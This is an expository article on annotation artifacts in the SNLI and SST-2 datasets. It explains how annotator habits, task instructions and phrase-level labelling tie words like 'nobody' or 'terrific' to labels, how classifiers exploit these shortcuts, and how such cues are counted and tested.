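# Annotation Artifacts in SNLI and SST-2: How Word-Label Correlations Become Shortcuts for Text Classifiers

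## The two datasets and what a word cue is

Text classifiers are programs that assign a label to a piece of text. Researchers train them on examples that people have labelled, then test them on more examples of the same kind. Two widely used English datasets come from Stanford University. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier has to decide how the second sentence relates to the first. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), consists of excerpts from film reviews, and the classifier has to decide whether each one is positive or negative. Both datasets contain words that occur mostly with one label, so a classifier can often pick the right label from such a word alone.

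Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example from SNLI in which the first sentence is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It is paired with three other sentences, each with a different label. The entailment is that at least three people are on a loading dock. The neutral sentence adds that the woman is selling the sticks to support her family. The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

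The first sentence is the premise, and each of the other three is a hypothesis. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral), given that the premise is true. For example, the woman may well have a family to support, but we can't tell from the premise, so that hypothesis is neutral.

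A reader without the premise could still make a decent guess at the third label because the hypothesis contains "not". The word "nobody" is an even better clue. Gururangan and colleagues' poster for the same paper pairs a premise about an older man in a red cap who is painting the Golden Gate Bridge with the hypothesis "Nobody wears a cap." SNLI's premises are mostly photo captions, which tend to describe somebody doing something, so a hypothesis that starts with "Nobody" will probably contradict its premise. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) counted words in the hypotheses of 133,629 SNLI training pairs. "Nobody" occurs 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions, compared with the roughly 33% expected for a word unrelated to the label.

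SST-2 is a dataset for sentiment classification. The classifier reads one piece of text, with no premise, and decides whether the opinion in it is favourable or unfavourable. Single words such as "dull" and "wonderful" carry a lot of information here too, but they got into the data in a different way.

### How SNLI was made

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues wanted an NLI dataset large enough to train neural networks (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). Hand-labelled datasets at the time had fewer than a thousand examples each, or a few thousand at most. They used captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photographs, as premises. They hired about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to write the hypotheses.

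Each worker saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions gave the example of two dogs running through a field, for which a worker could write that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), or that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). Separate guidance warned against reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few workers had done. The hypotheses had no minimum length and averaged 8.3 words and punctuation marks, compared with 14.1 for the premises. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SNLI*, workers earned 10 to 50 US cents per task.

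SNLI ties both sentences to one photograph, so the worker can assume that they describe the same scene. This solved an old problem in deciding what counts as a contradiction. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking.

The corpus has 570,152 pairs: 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development (tuning a model before the final test) and 10,000 for testing. About 4,000 of the training pairs have premises from Visual Genome, a different caption collection. The three labels are almost equally common because every worker had to write one hypothesis for each. Potts, one of the corpus's creators, gives the training counts in a course notebook as 183,416 entailments, 183,187 contradictions and 182,764 neutral pairs, plus 785 with no agreed label.

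Those 785 come from the validation step. For about 10% of the pairs (56,941 in the paper's text, 56,951 in its table), Bowman and colleagues asked four more people to choose a label, which made five votes including the writer's. A label with at least three votes became the gold label, which counts as correct. All five people agreed on 58% of the pairs, and no label reached three votes on 2%. The Hugging Face copy marks pairs without a gold label as −1, and users have to filter them out before training. The gold label matched the writer's label 91.2% of the time. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs, with a Fleiss kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60, against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

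All the development and test pairs went through this check, but by subtraction, only about 37,000 of the 550,152 training pairs had extra votes. For the other 93% or so, the label is the one the writer was aiming for.

### From film reviews to SST-2

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, described in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, from 10,662 review excerpts that Pang and Lee had collected from the website Rotten Tomatoes in 2005. Half were labeled positive and half negative. These labels reflected the verdict of the whole review, not the excerpt, and Socher and colleagues replaced them with new ones.

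A parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, turned the excerpts into trees of nested phrases. It split about 1,100 of the excerpts into more than one sentence, which brought the total to 11,855 sentences. The trees contained 215,154 distinct phrases, from single words to complete sentences. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions, which started at neutral. Workers saw the phrases in random order so that the surrounding sentence would not influence their ratings. Most workers chose one of a few marked positions, and the ratings reduce to five grades from very negative to very positive.

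Every phrase was rated to show how sentiment builds up or flips as words combine. The paper gives the example of a film that "does n't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". The phrase "intelligent humor" is positive but the whole sentence is negative, so a model that only adds up pleasant words gets it wrong.

SST-2 drops the neutral items and merges the remaining grades into positive and negative. For whole sentences, this reduces the original split of 8,544 for training, 1,101 for development and 2,210 for testing to 6,920, 872 and 1,821. Most people encounter SST-2 through GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled to compare models. GLUE's version has 67,349 training examples, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue.

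| Dataset | Training | Development | Test | One example is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,152 | 10,000 | 10,000 | a premise and a hypothesis |
| SST, five grades | 8,544 | 1,101 | 2,210 | a whole sentence |
| SST, two classes, sentences only | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 | a whole sentence |
| SST-2 as in GLUE | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 | a phrase or sentence in training, a whole sentence otherwise |

Wang and colleagues write that they use only sentence-level labels. That fits the development and test sets, whose sizes match the sentence counts exactly, but it cannot be right for the training set, because only 6,920 non-neutral sentences are available for training. The other training examples are phrases, some of them one word long. Training on phrases was already common practice, and *Learning to Compose over Tree Structures via POS Tags* (2018) says that earlier work did so. The practice makes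 published scores hard to compare. A model page on Hugging Face warns readers not to compare its result, from a model trained on the 6,920 sentences alone, with results on GLUE's SST-2.

The phrases affect word counts in two ways. Socher and colleagues found that most short phrases are neutral, so removing neutral items discards most single words and keeps those that raters found positive or negative. Phrases also nest inside one another, so one use of a word by one reviewer can appear in several training examples.

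### Who wrote the words

SNLI workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label they already had. When the hypothesis had to be false, for example, they looked for words that would make it false. The sentences in SST were written by reviewers who had no idea that anyone would rate them phrase by phrase, and the labels were added later. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, make a similar distinction among NLI datasets. They call a dataset *elicited* if people wrote its hypotheses, and *judged* if people only labelled pairs that a program had put together. SNLI is elicited. SST is not an NLI dataset, but it is closer to the judged kind.

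When a word correlates with a label in SNLI, a likely cause is some habit of the people who wrote the hypotheses. In SST-2, the correlation may just come from the word's meaning. "Dull" appears in negative phrases because calling a film dull is a criticism.

### Artifacts, word cues and shortcuts

A *word cue* is a single word whose presence changes the probability of a label in the dataset. The usual measure is p(label | word), the share of the word's occurrences that fall in examples with that label. Proebsting and Poliak found that p(contradiction | "nobody") is 0.93. Poliak and colleagues had earlier found 52 occurrences of "Nobody", all in contradictions, but small counts can produce more extreme proportions than large ones. Cues can also be longer than one word. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists word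 pairs, including "a human", which occurs 1,236 times in SNLI, 93% of them in entailments.

An *annotation artifact* is a pattern that predicts the label because of how the data were written, chosen or labelled. Counting alone cannot establish that a pattern arose this way. People also disagree about how broadly the term applies. Course slides from Stanford (2020) include any dataset bias that would make a system vulnerable to attack, even one with a good linguistic reason behind it. Their tricky case is negation, which is the natural way to contradict someone. Yet one could write a dataset in which negation goes with the other labels, and no human reader would be confused. On that view, "nobody" is an artifact even if workers had good reason to use it.

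A single cue rarely covers much of the data. "Nobody" appears in fewer than one in 200 of the hypotheses that Proebsting and Poliak counted. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, tagged 100 random test pairs by hand and found one where the writer had made a contradiction by inserting a negation. But there are many cues, and together they can predict many of the labels. A classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on the hypotheses alone labelled 67% of the test set correctly.

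Word cues and artifacts are properties of the dataset, while a *shortcut* is a decision rule in the trained model. A shortcut works on data like the training set but fails where the cue no longer predicts the label. A dataset can contain many cues that a given model makes little use of, so finding out whether the model uses them requires separate tests.

### Why the ordinary test set does not show the problem

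Classifiers are usually tested on data set aside before training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy example to show what this test misses. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern, but failed when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the first test, since the moons were smaller, so a score on pictures of that kind could not show whether the network was using shape, position or pixel count.

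Two rules can differ in accuracy only on examples where they give different answers. If the intended rule and the shortcut disagree on 1% of the examples from a source, their expected scores on a test set from that source differ by at most one percentage point, however badly the shortcut would do on data from other sources.

A classifier could label every hypothesis containing "nobody" a contradiction. At the rates in Proebsting and Poliak's count, only about 44 of SNLI's 10,000 test pairs would contain the word, and the classifier would be wrong on about three of them. SNLI keeps each Flickr caption in a single split, so a model can't score well by remembering premises. The cues remain, because the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses in all three splits under the same instructions. The Stanford NLP Group's web page for the corpus lists test accuracies that rise from 78.2% for the best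 2015 feature-based model to 93.1% in 2021. Those figures don't show how much of the rise comes from better inference and how much from better use of cues.

A test where the cue points to the wrong label exposes a shortcut. An SNLI-style example is the hypothesis "Nobody is in the street" paired with a premise about an empty street, which makes it an entailment. Socher and colleagues ran a small test like this for sentiment in 2013. On the ordinary test sentences, a classifier that used only words and adjacent word pairs scored 83.1%, and their own model, which followed the parse tree, scored 85.4%. They then negated 21 positive sentences and checked whether each model changed its answer from positive to negative. The tree model did so for 71.4% of them and the word-pair classifier for 19.0%. The gap between the models grew from about two points to more than fifty, though 21 sentences is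 a very small sample.

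## How sentence writers and labellers tie words to labels

Most of SNLI's word cues seem to come from habits that the hypothesis writers shared. Gururangan and colleagues inferred these habits from the finished text, without observing anyone writing. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance, then worked out how someone doing the task might have arrived at the top words for each label.

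### Habits behind each SNLI label

A worker writing an entailment needs a sentence that must be true given the caption, and a safe way to write one is to say less than the caption does. Workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and words for men and women with "person" or "human". Bowman and colleagues give a typical pair from the development set, with the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport."

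A neutral hypothesis must add something the caption leaves open. Many workers added an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", or a superlative such as "first" or "favorite". Others gave a reason or a purpose, which made "because" more common in neutral sentences. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* finds the same habit in word pairs such as "waiting for" and "practicing for". In Proebsting and Poliak's count, 94% of the uses of "vacation" and 83% of those of "birthday" are in neutral hypotheses. Such details rarely appear in captions but could be true of many photos.

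For contradictions, some workers negated the caption with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Others replaced the activity with one that could not be happening at the same time. "Sleeping" rules out nearly anything else a person in a photo might be doing. In one development pair, the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping." "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times in Proebsting and Poliak's sample, nearly three times as often as "Nobody", and 84% of those uses are in contradictions. "Naked" contradicts any caption that describes clothes. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the frequency of "cat" to the many photos of dogs, since swapping the animal makes the caption false.

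Each of these is a reasonable way to do the task. The words become cues because many workers chose the same approaches and seldom used those words for the other labels. "Sleeping" would be a natural word in an entailment if the caption described a sleeping baby, but there are too few such captions to balance the contradictions that use the word.

### The example in the instructions

The example of the two dogs in a field, which every worker saw, contains several of these habits.

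| Label | Sentence in the instructions | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | "Dogs" becomes "animals", the field becomes "outdoors", and the number disappears |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Adds a purpose |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Replaces the activity |

"Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most strongly associated with entailment. "Couch" occurs 477 times in Proebsting and Poliak's SNLI sample, and 81% of those uses are in contradictions. The instructions explain that the third sentence is false because the dogs can't be running and sitting at once. A worker who took this as advice would look for an incompatible activity every time.

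Gururangan and colleagues think that the example in the instructions primed the workers, and the matching words make this plausible. But the example contains no negation, so "nobody" and "never" must have another source. Some of the matches could also have arisen without priming. "Outdoors", for instance, is an obvious generalisation for a caption about a beach or a field.

### Length and overlap

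The same habits make neutral hypotheses longer, because writers add details to them, and entailments shorter, because writers leave details out. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. If length were unrelated to the label, each share would be about a third.

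Some workers apparently wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, in any order, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three labels are about equally common, labelling every such hypothesis an entailment would be right about 96% of the time, but only about 3% of pairs have such a hypothesis.

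A classifier can detect length from the hypothesis alone, but it needs both the premise and the hypothesis to detect their overlap. A test that hides the premise will therefore miss the overlap cue.

### Language models given the same instructions

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted these habits to write quickly. If haste were the only cause, a writer with no reason to hurry should produce fewer cues. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI workers' instructions to four language models: GPT-4, Llama-2 70B, Mistral 7B and PaLM 2. After the instructions, the prompt showed the dog example a second time to demonstrate the output format. Each model wrote three hypotheses per caption for about a third of SNLI's training premises, which gave 133,629 training pairs per model, plus 6,525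 pairs for evaluation.

The researchers checked the labels of 300 pairs from each writer by hand. They agreed with only 77% of PaLM 2's labels and dropped that model. For the other writers, they trained hypothesis-only classifiers, which are not given the premise. They used Naive Bayes, a simple method that combines the evidence from individual words, and BERT, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text, which they trained further on this task.

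| Writer | Labels the researchers agreed with | Agreement on entailments | Hypothesis-only accuracy, Naive Bayes | Hypothesis-only accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 92.7% | 87% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama-2 70B | 89.7% | 73% | 85% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 70% | 80% | 86% |

The language models produced much stronger cues than the workers did. Checking that labels are correct will not reveal this problem, because GPT-4's labels were slightly more accurate than the workers'. BERT's 96% accuracy on GPT-4's data is even higher than the researchers' own agreement with the labels. This is possible because BERT is scored against the label GPT-4 was asked to write for, and a sentence's wording can indicate that the label was entailment even if the sentence fails to be one.

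GPT-4's hypotheses also seem to follow many of the same patterns as the workers'. A BERT classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new ones by the workers. Like the workers, the models used general words such as "person" for entailments, added emotions and intentions to neutral sentences, and wrote contradictions with negations or incompatible activities.

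However, the models repeated phrases far more often. GPT-4 wrote about 44,500 contradictions, one for each premise, and more than 10,000 of them (over a fifth) contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". Mistral used "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. Naive Bayes classifiers that used only the ten most informative words passed 60% accuracy on every model's data, but on SNLI such a classifier barely beat always guessing the most common label.

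Several of the strongest cues also appear in the prompt. "Outdoors" points to entailment for all three models, and 97% of GPT-4's 8,182 uses are in that class. In Mistral's data, 99% of the 16,707 uses of "There" are in entailments, and both "sitting" and "couch" point to contradiction. "Catch" is a neutral cue for Llama. Language models are known to copy from their prompts, so copying is a likely cause. (The researchers also count Llama's "Someone" as a word from the prompt, but the prompt they print has only "Some".) Copying can't explain every cue, since "swimming", "person" and "friends" are also strong cues but aren't in the prompt.

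These results suggest that the task and its instructions are enough to produce the habits without haste, at least in a writer trained on human text. However, the models may have seen SNLI during training. The models' hypotheses shared few words with the workers' for the same premise and label, with an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.2 (0 means no words in common, 1 means identical sets of words). Proebsting and Poliak add in their fuller 2025 paper that a manual review of thousands of examples found different content, not just paraphrases. Copying of whole sentences is therefore unlikely, but a model could still have learned the workers' general approach. The researchers tried to check this with models whose training data are public, but those models could not write accurate entailments.

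The amount of repetition is harder to interpret, because SNLI had about 2,500 writers, while a single model wrote each of these datasets. Each premise also went to the model in a separate request, so it had no access to its earlier answers, thousands of which already used the swimming pool. The models also did not get the workers' guidance against reusing sentences. The study used a single prompt, and other wordings might give different results. The 2025 paper uses the same 2023 models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

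### Where SST-2's cues come from

SST-2's reviewers were not writing to fit a label, and its cues have at least three other sources.

Word-label correlations in SST-2 come partly from the reviewers' choice of words. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, lists ten word rules that predict the label in SST-2. Nine are sets of single words, such as "best", "terrific" and "perfect" for positive or "worst", "cheap" and "lazy" for negative. The tenth is a set of short phrases, including "not enough" and "too much". *UNMASK* connects this reliance on single words to SST-2's short sentences, which average 19 tokens, compared with 231 in IMDB, another dataset of film reviews. A short excerpt leaves a reviewer little room to praise one thing and then criticise another.

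These words express opinions, but their meaning doesn't determine the label. A reviewer could write that a film is "far from terrific" or that it "makes the worst of its rivals look good". Such sentences are less common than plain praise and criticism, so the counts reflect both what the words mean and how reviewers usually use them.

The choice of films also ties words to labels. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a classifier trained on the Pang and Lee reviews behind SST. The classifier gives large positive weights to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also to "animated" and "spielberg". It gives a larger negative weight to "seagal" (the actor Steven Seagal, best known for martial-arts films) than to "failure". The two names express no opinion, but they predict the label because reviewers in the collection liked some people's films more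 than others'. A different set of films could reverse the pattern.

That classifier did not use SST-2's own labels. A rater who saw "spielberg" alone would probably have called it neutral, and SST-2 leaves out neutral items. The name can still appear in SST-2 inside a longer phrase that expresses an opinion, so a weaker form of the cue may remain.

The third source is that Socher and colleagues' workers rated phrases out of context. Suppose a reviewer calls a film "not funny". A rater who sees only "funny" will probably mark it as positive, and one who sees "not funny" will mark it as negative. If both phrases are in the training set, "funny" occurs once with a positive label and once with a negative label, even though the reviewer used it only once, to complain. If only whole sentences were labelled, "funny" would occur once, with a negative label. Rating phrases separately therefore pulls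 p(label | word) towards the word's usual connotation. For one-word training examples, the label is a rating of the word itself.

### A model of biased writing

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) describe a simple mathematical model of how a bias like this builds up in a dataset. The model starts from an imaginary pool of sentences in which no single word is correlated with the label. For example, half of the sentences containing "amazing" are positive and half are negative. The writer draws a sentence at random. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, the writer discards it with probability *r* and draws again. Otherwise, the writer keeps it.

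Suppose that 200 of the sentences drawn contain "amazing". On average, 100 are positive and the writer keeps them all. The other 100 are negative and the writer keeps 100(1 − *r*) of them. The positive share is then:

p(positive | "amazing") = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

Drawing again doesn't change this ratio because every new draw follows the same rule. Gardner and colleagues derive the same answer more formally. Let *f* be the share of sentences in the pool that contain the word, and *q* the probability that a finished example contains the word and is positive. The writer gets such an example on the first draw with probability *f*/2. The writer rejects the first draw with probability *fr*/2 and starts over, with the same chance *q* of getting such an example. So *q* = *f*/2 + (*fr*/2)*q*, which gives *q* = *f*/(2 − *fr*). By similar reasoning, the probability that a finished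 example contains the word, with either label, is (2*f* − *fr*)/(2 − *fr*). Dividing the first result by the second gives 1/(2 − *r*). The *f* cancels, so rare and common words with the same *r* are equally biased.

The calculation extends to three labels. If the writer discards a sentence containing the word with probability *r* under each of the two "wrong" labels, then for every 100 examples kept with the favoured label there are 200(1 − *r*) with the others, so the favoured label's share is 1/(3 − 2*r*). SNLI's workers had to produce one sentence for each label, so a worker who discarded a sentence would have had to write another for the same label. This makes almost no difference to the result for words that appear in only a small share of sentences.

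| Probability of discarding, *r* | p(label \| word), two labels | p(label \| word), three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% |

Discarding half of the unwanted sentences gives 67% with two labels and 50% with three. Solving the formulas for *r* gives *r* = 2 − 1/*p* for two labels and *r* = (3 − 1/*p*)/2 for three, where *p* is the observed share. A share of 99% implies an *r* of about 0.990 with two labels and 0.995 with three. For SNLI, the 93% for "Nobody" implies an *r* of about 0.96, and the 84% for "sleeping" about 0.90.

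Gardner and colleagues say their model is meant only to approximate the outcome, not to describe how people think. A worker writing an entailment probably doesn't think of a sentence with "nobody" and then reject it 96% of the time. More likely, the word doesn't come to mind. The model also assumes that the unbiased share is equal for all labels, which is easier to accept for "sleeping" in SNLI than for "amazing" in film reviews.

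Under this model, a larger dataset doesn't reduce the bias, because the expected share depends on *r* and not on *n*, the number of times the word occurs. More data only tends to bring the measured share closer to its biased expected value. With two labels and an *r* of 0.1, for example, the expected share is 52.6%. With 100 occurrences, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 5 percentage points, so the bias is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 occurrences, the standard error is about half a point, and the expected share is more than five standard errors from 50%. The bias is then easy to detect, and a classifier has much more consistent evidence to learn from.

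One formula in the paper appears to contain an error. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* occurrences, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which with *p* = 1/(2 − *r*) comes to:

(1 − *r*) / ((2 − *r*)² *n*)

Gardner and colleagues print this variance with the whole fraction (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)² squared before dividing by *n*. At *r* = 0, their version gives 1/(16*n*), but the variance for a fair coin is 1/(4*n*), so the printed formula would make the standard error half what it should be. The argument about larger datasets still holds, because both versions shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. The paper's statistical test uses the standard formula, so the mistake does not affect it.

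### Whether more annotators would help

Adding more writers reduces the bias only if their habits differ, for example if some associate "cat" with contradictions and others with neutral sentences. In the rejection model, a mix of writers who contribute equal amounts gives roughly the same result as one writer with their average *r*. A thousand people who all have an *r* of 0.9 for "sleeping" produce the same expected share as one such person.

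Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested how much of the pattern in a dataset comes from individual annotators. One of their three datasets was MultiNLI, the successor to SNLI, for which workers wrote hypotheses in the same way as for SNLI but about texts from many genres. The other two, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, contain multiple-choice questions written by much smaller groups.

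Telling a BERT classifier who had written each example raised its accuracy on MultiNLI from 82.9% to 84.5% and on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When trained to recognise the five most productive writers in each dataset from the text alone, BERT did well on CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) between 0.76 and 0.91. Its scores on MultiNLI were all below 0.5.

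In their most informative test, Geva and colleagues kept some writers' examples out of the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on groups of unseen writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. On MultiNLI, the difference ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5. A loss could mean that the classifier had relied on the habits of the writers in its training data, or just that the new writers' examples were harder. To separate these explanations, they moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set. On the two question datasets, accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so familiarity with the writer mattered a lot. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the differences there came mostly from how hard the examples were.

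Personal style is a problem in small datasets with a few dominant writers, so Geva and colleagues recommend using different people for the training and test sets. It seems to be a minor problem in MultiNLI, which had 380 writers. SNLI had several times as many, so its cues are probably habits that most writers shared. Splitting the data by writer would not reveal these cues, because the writers in the test set would have the same habits.

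A later experiment supports this. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had a pool of 19 professional annotators write hypotheses for sentences from Wikipedia. The annotators got regular feedback that discouraged systematic patterns, but with the usual task they still produced the usual cues. The word "never" occurred 255 times, 231 of them in contradictions. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 57.9% on their data, compared with 56.8% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size.

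Changing the task had a much larger effect than changing the annotators. In one version, annotators saw a whole paragraph instead of a sentence, and hypothesis-only accuracy fell to 48.3%. In another, they edited a copy of the premise instead of starting with an empty text box, and accuracy fell to 40.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. Noisier labels can't explain the drop, because a classifier that saw both sentences lost only about two points, from 84.8% to 82.9%. A writer who starts from an existing sentence has less need to invent a general-purpose contradiction such as "The man is sleeping." Despite their weaker cues, the edited data were less useful for preparing models for other language tasks.

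### Bias from the instructions

Writers may share habits because they all read the same instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared the examples in the instructions for 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, with the text that workers wrote. On average, 73% of a dataset's instruction examples followed a single pattern, as did about 60% of the collected data. In the part of the MC-TACO dataset about how long events last, all three instruction examples contained "how long", and so did 88% of the questions in the test set.

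This could mean only that "how long" is the natural way to ask about duration. To find out, Parmar and colleagues had 10 graduate students write questions from the instructions, with or without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without, so some of the pattern would have been there anyway. For another dataset, the pattern "What is the name" fell from 32% to 8% without the examples. Leaving out the examples also roughly doubled the number of different patterns. Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but the differences are large.

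Adding more examples may not fix this either. Quoref, another of the datasets, had 11 examples in its instructions, more than most. About 36% of those examples followed the main pattern, but workers used it in 57% of the training questions. The variety of the examples probably matters more than their number, and Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection.

A repeated phrase is not always a word cue. Repeating "How long" makes the questions monotonous but doesn't reveal the answer. SNLI's instructions are riskier because they show one sentence for each label, so a worker who imitates a sentence's wording also copies its link to the label. Parmar and colleagues did not study NLI datasets, and neither Gururangan and colleagues nor Proebsting and Poliak collected hypotheses without the dog example, so it remains unclear how much of SNLI's bias comes from that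 example.

### Labelling without writing

Researchers could also avoid the writers' habits by having workers label existing sentences. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, used software to find pairs of similar sentences in news articles and Wikipedia, and asked workers only to label them. For comparison, other workers wrote hypotheses in the usual way. "Never" and "any" were again among the words most strongly associated with contradiction in the written data, but the negation words were not among the top three in the matched pairs.

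Other cues took their place. In the matched Wikipedia pairs, the top words for contradiction were "census", "population" and "2010", perhaps because sentences about two different towns tend to give different numbers. Like "spielberg" in the film reviews, these words reflect which texts ended up in the dataset. The overlap cue also became much stronger. In the matched news pairs, the premise and hypothesis shared 47% of their distinct words on average when the label was entailment, and 22% to 23% otherwise. In the written news pairs, the averages were about 24% and 18%. These datasets had only a few thousand examples each, so the top words are not very reliable as evidence, but the difference in overlap is large and appears in both the news and the Wikipedia data.

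## Counting words against labels and testing the result

A simple count can reveal most word cues. The analyst chooses which text to count, splits it into words, decides how to treat repeated words, and calculates the share of each word's occurrences under each label. Plotting those shares against word frequency, with a curve showing what chance could produce, separates likely cues from noise.

### Deciding what to count

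In NLI, the result depends on whether the count covers premises, hypotheses or both. SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, so the words in premises are spread almost evenly across the labels, and counting them hides cues in the hypotheses. Suppose "sleeping" occurs in 100 hypotheses, of which 84 are contradictions, and also in 100 premises, each paired with one hypothesis per label. The contradiction share is 84% in the hypotheses alone but falls to 184 out of 400, or 46%, when both fields are counted.

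Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted words in premises and hypotheses together. This makes little difference for "nobody", because the premises are photo captions, which rarely contain the word. They found it in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs in SNLI's training set, a share of 99.5%. Proebsting and Poliak's figure of 93% for 592 occurrences is hard to reconcile with this count, because it implies about 41 exceptions in a sample of a training set that has only 13. Their figure probably includes smoothing or another adjustment. Using 99.5% instead raises the *r* for "nobody" in the rejection model from about 0.96 to 0.997.

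The next choice is how to split the text into words. Gardner and colleagues removed punctuation and split at spaces. Removing punctuation turns "there's" into "theres", which is among the 50 words that Serrano and colleagues found most associated with entailment. Poliak and colleagues kept capital letters. In their word list for MPE, an NLI dataset built from several captions of the same photo, "Children" and "children" have separate entries, so each entry undercounts the word. Searching for strings instead of words causes a different error. One of the SST-2 rules in *UNMASK* searches for "not as" anywhere in the text, so it would also match "not ashamed".

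A word may also occur more than once in an example. Gardner and colleagues counted every occurrence, while Serrano and colleagues counted a word once per example. Counting it once is safer for a significance test, because a sentence that uses "the" three times still has only one label. The choice matters mainly for very common words, since a hypothesis of about eight tokens rarely repeats any others.

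Some researchers drop stop words, common function words such as "the" and "of". Serrano and colleagues did so because these words are so frequent that they tend to get high scores. But this filter can also remove words that give away the label. "No" and "because" are both in Poliak and colleagues' list of give-away words for SNLI, but neither is in the lists by Serrano and colleagues, probably because standard stop-word lists include them. It is better to score every word first and decide later which ones to ignore.

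### Shares and pointwise mutual information

The basic measure comes straight from the counts:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Its weakness is that rare words easily get extreme shares. A word that occurs once always has a share of 100% for some label. Poliak and colleagues therefore left out words with fewer than five occurrences, but a low minimum doesn't solve the problem. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022), a study of Chinese datasets in which the task is to decide whether two questions match, defines a biased word as one with at least three occurrences and a share of at least 80% for one label. By that definition, 15,864 of the 58,230 words in one dataset (27%) are biased. But if the two labels are equally common, a word that is unrelated to the label and occurs three times has a 25% chance of getting the same label each time, so many of those 15,864 words could meet the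 definition by chance.

The formula for pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Gururangan and colleagues used to rank SNLI's words, is:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))] = log [p(label | word) / p(label)]

In a dataset with equally common labels, p(label) is constant, so PMI ranks words in the same order as p(label | word). Gardner and colleagues point out that words occurring only once would top a strict PMI ranking. In SNLI, a single occurrence is enough for a word to reach the highest possible PMI, which is log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms.

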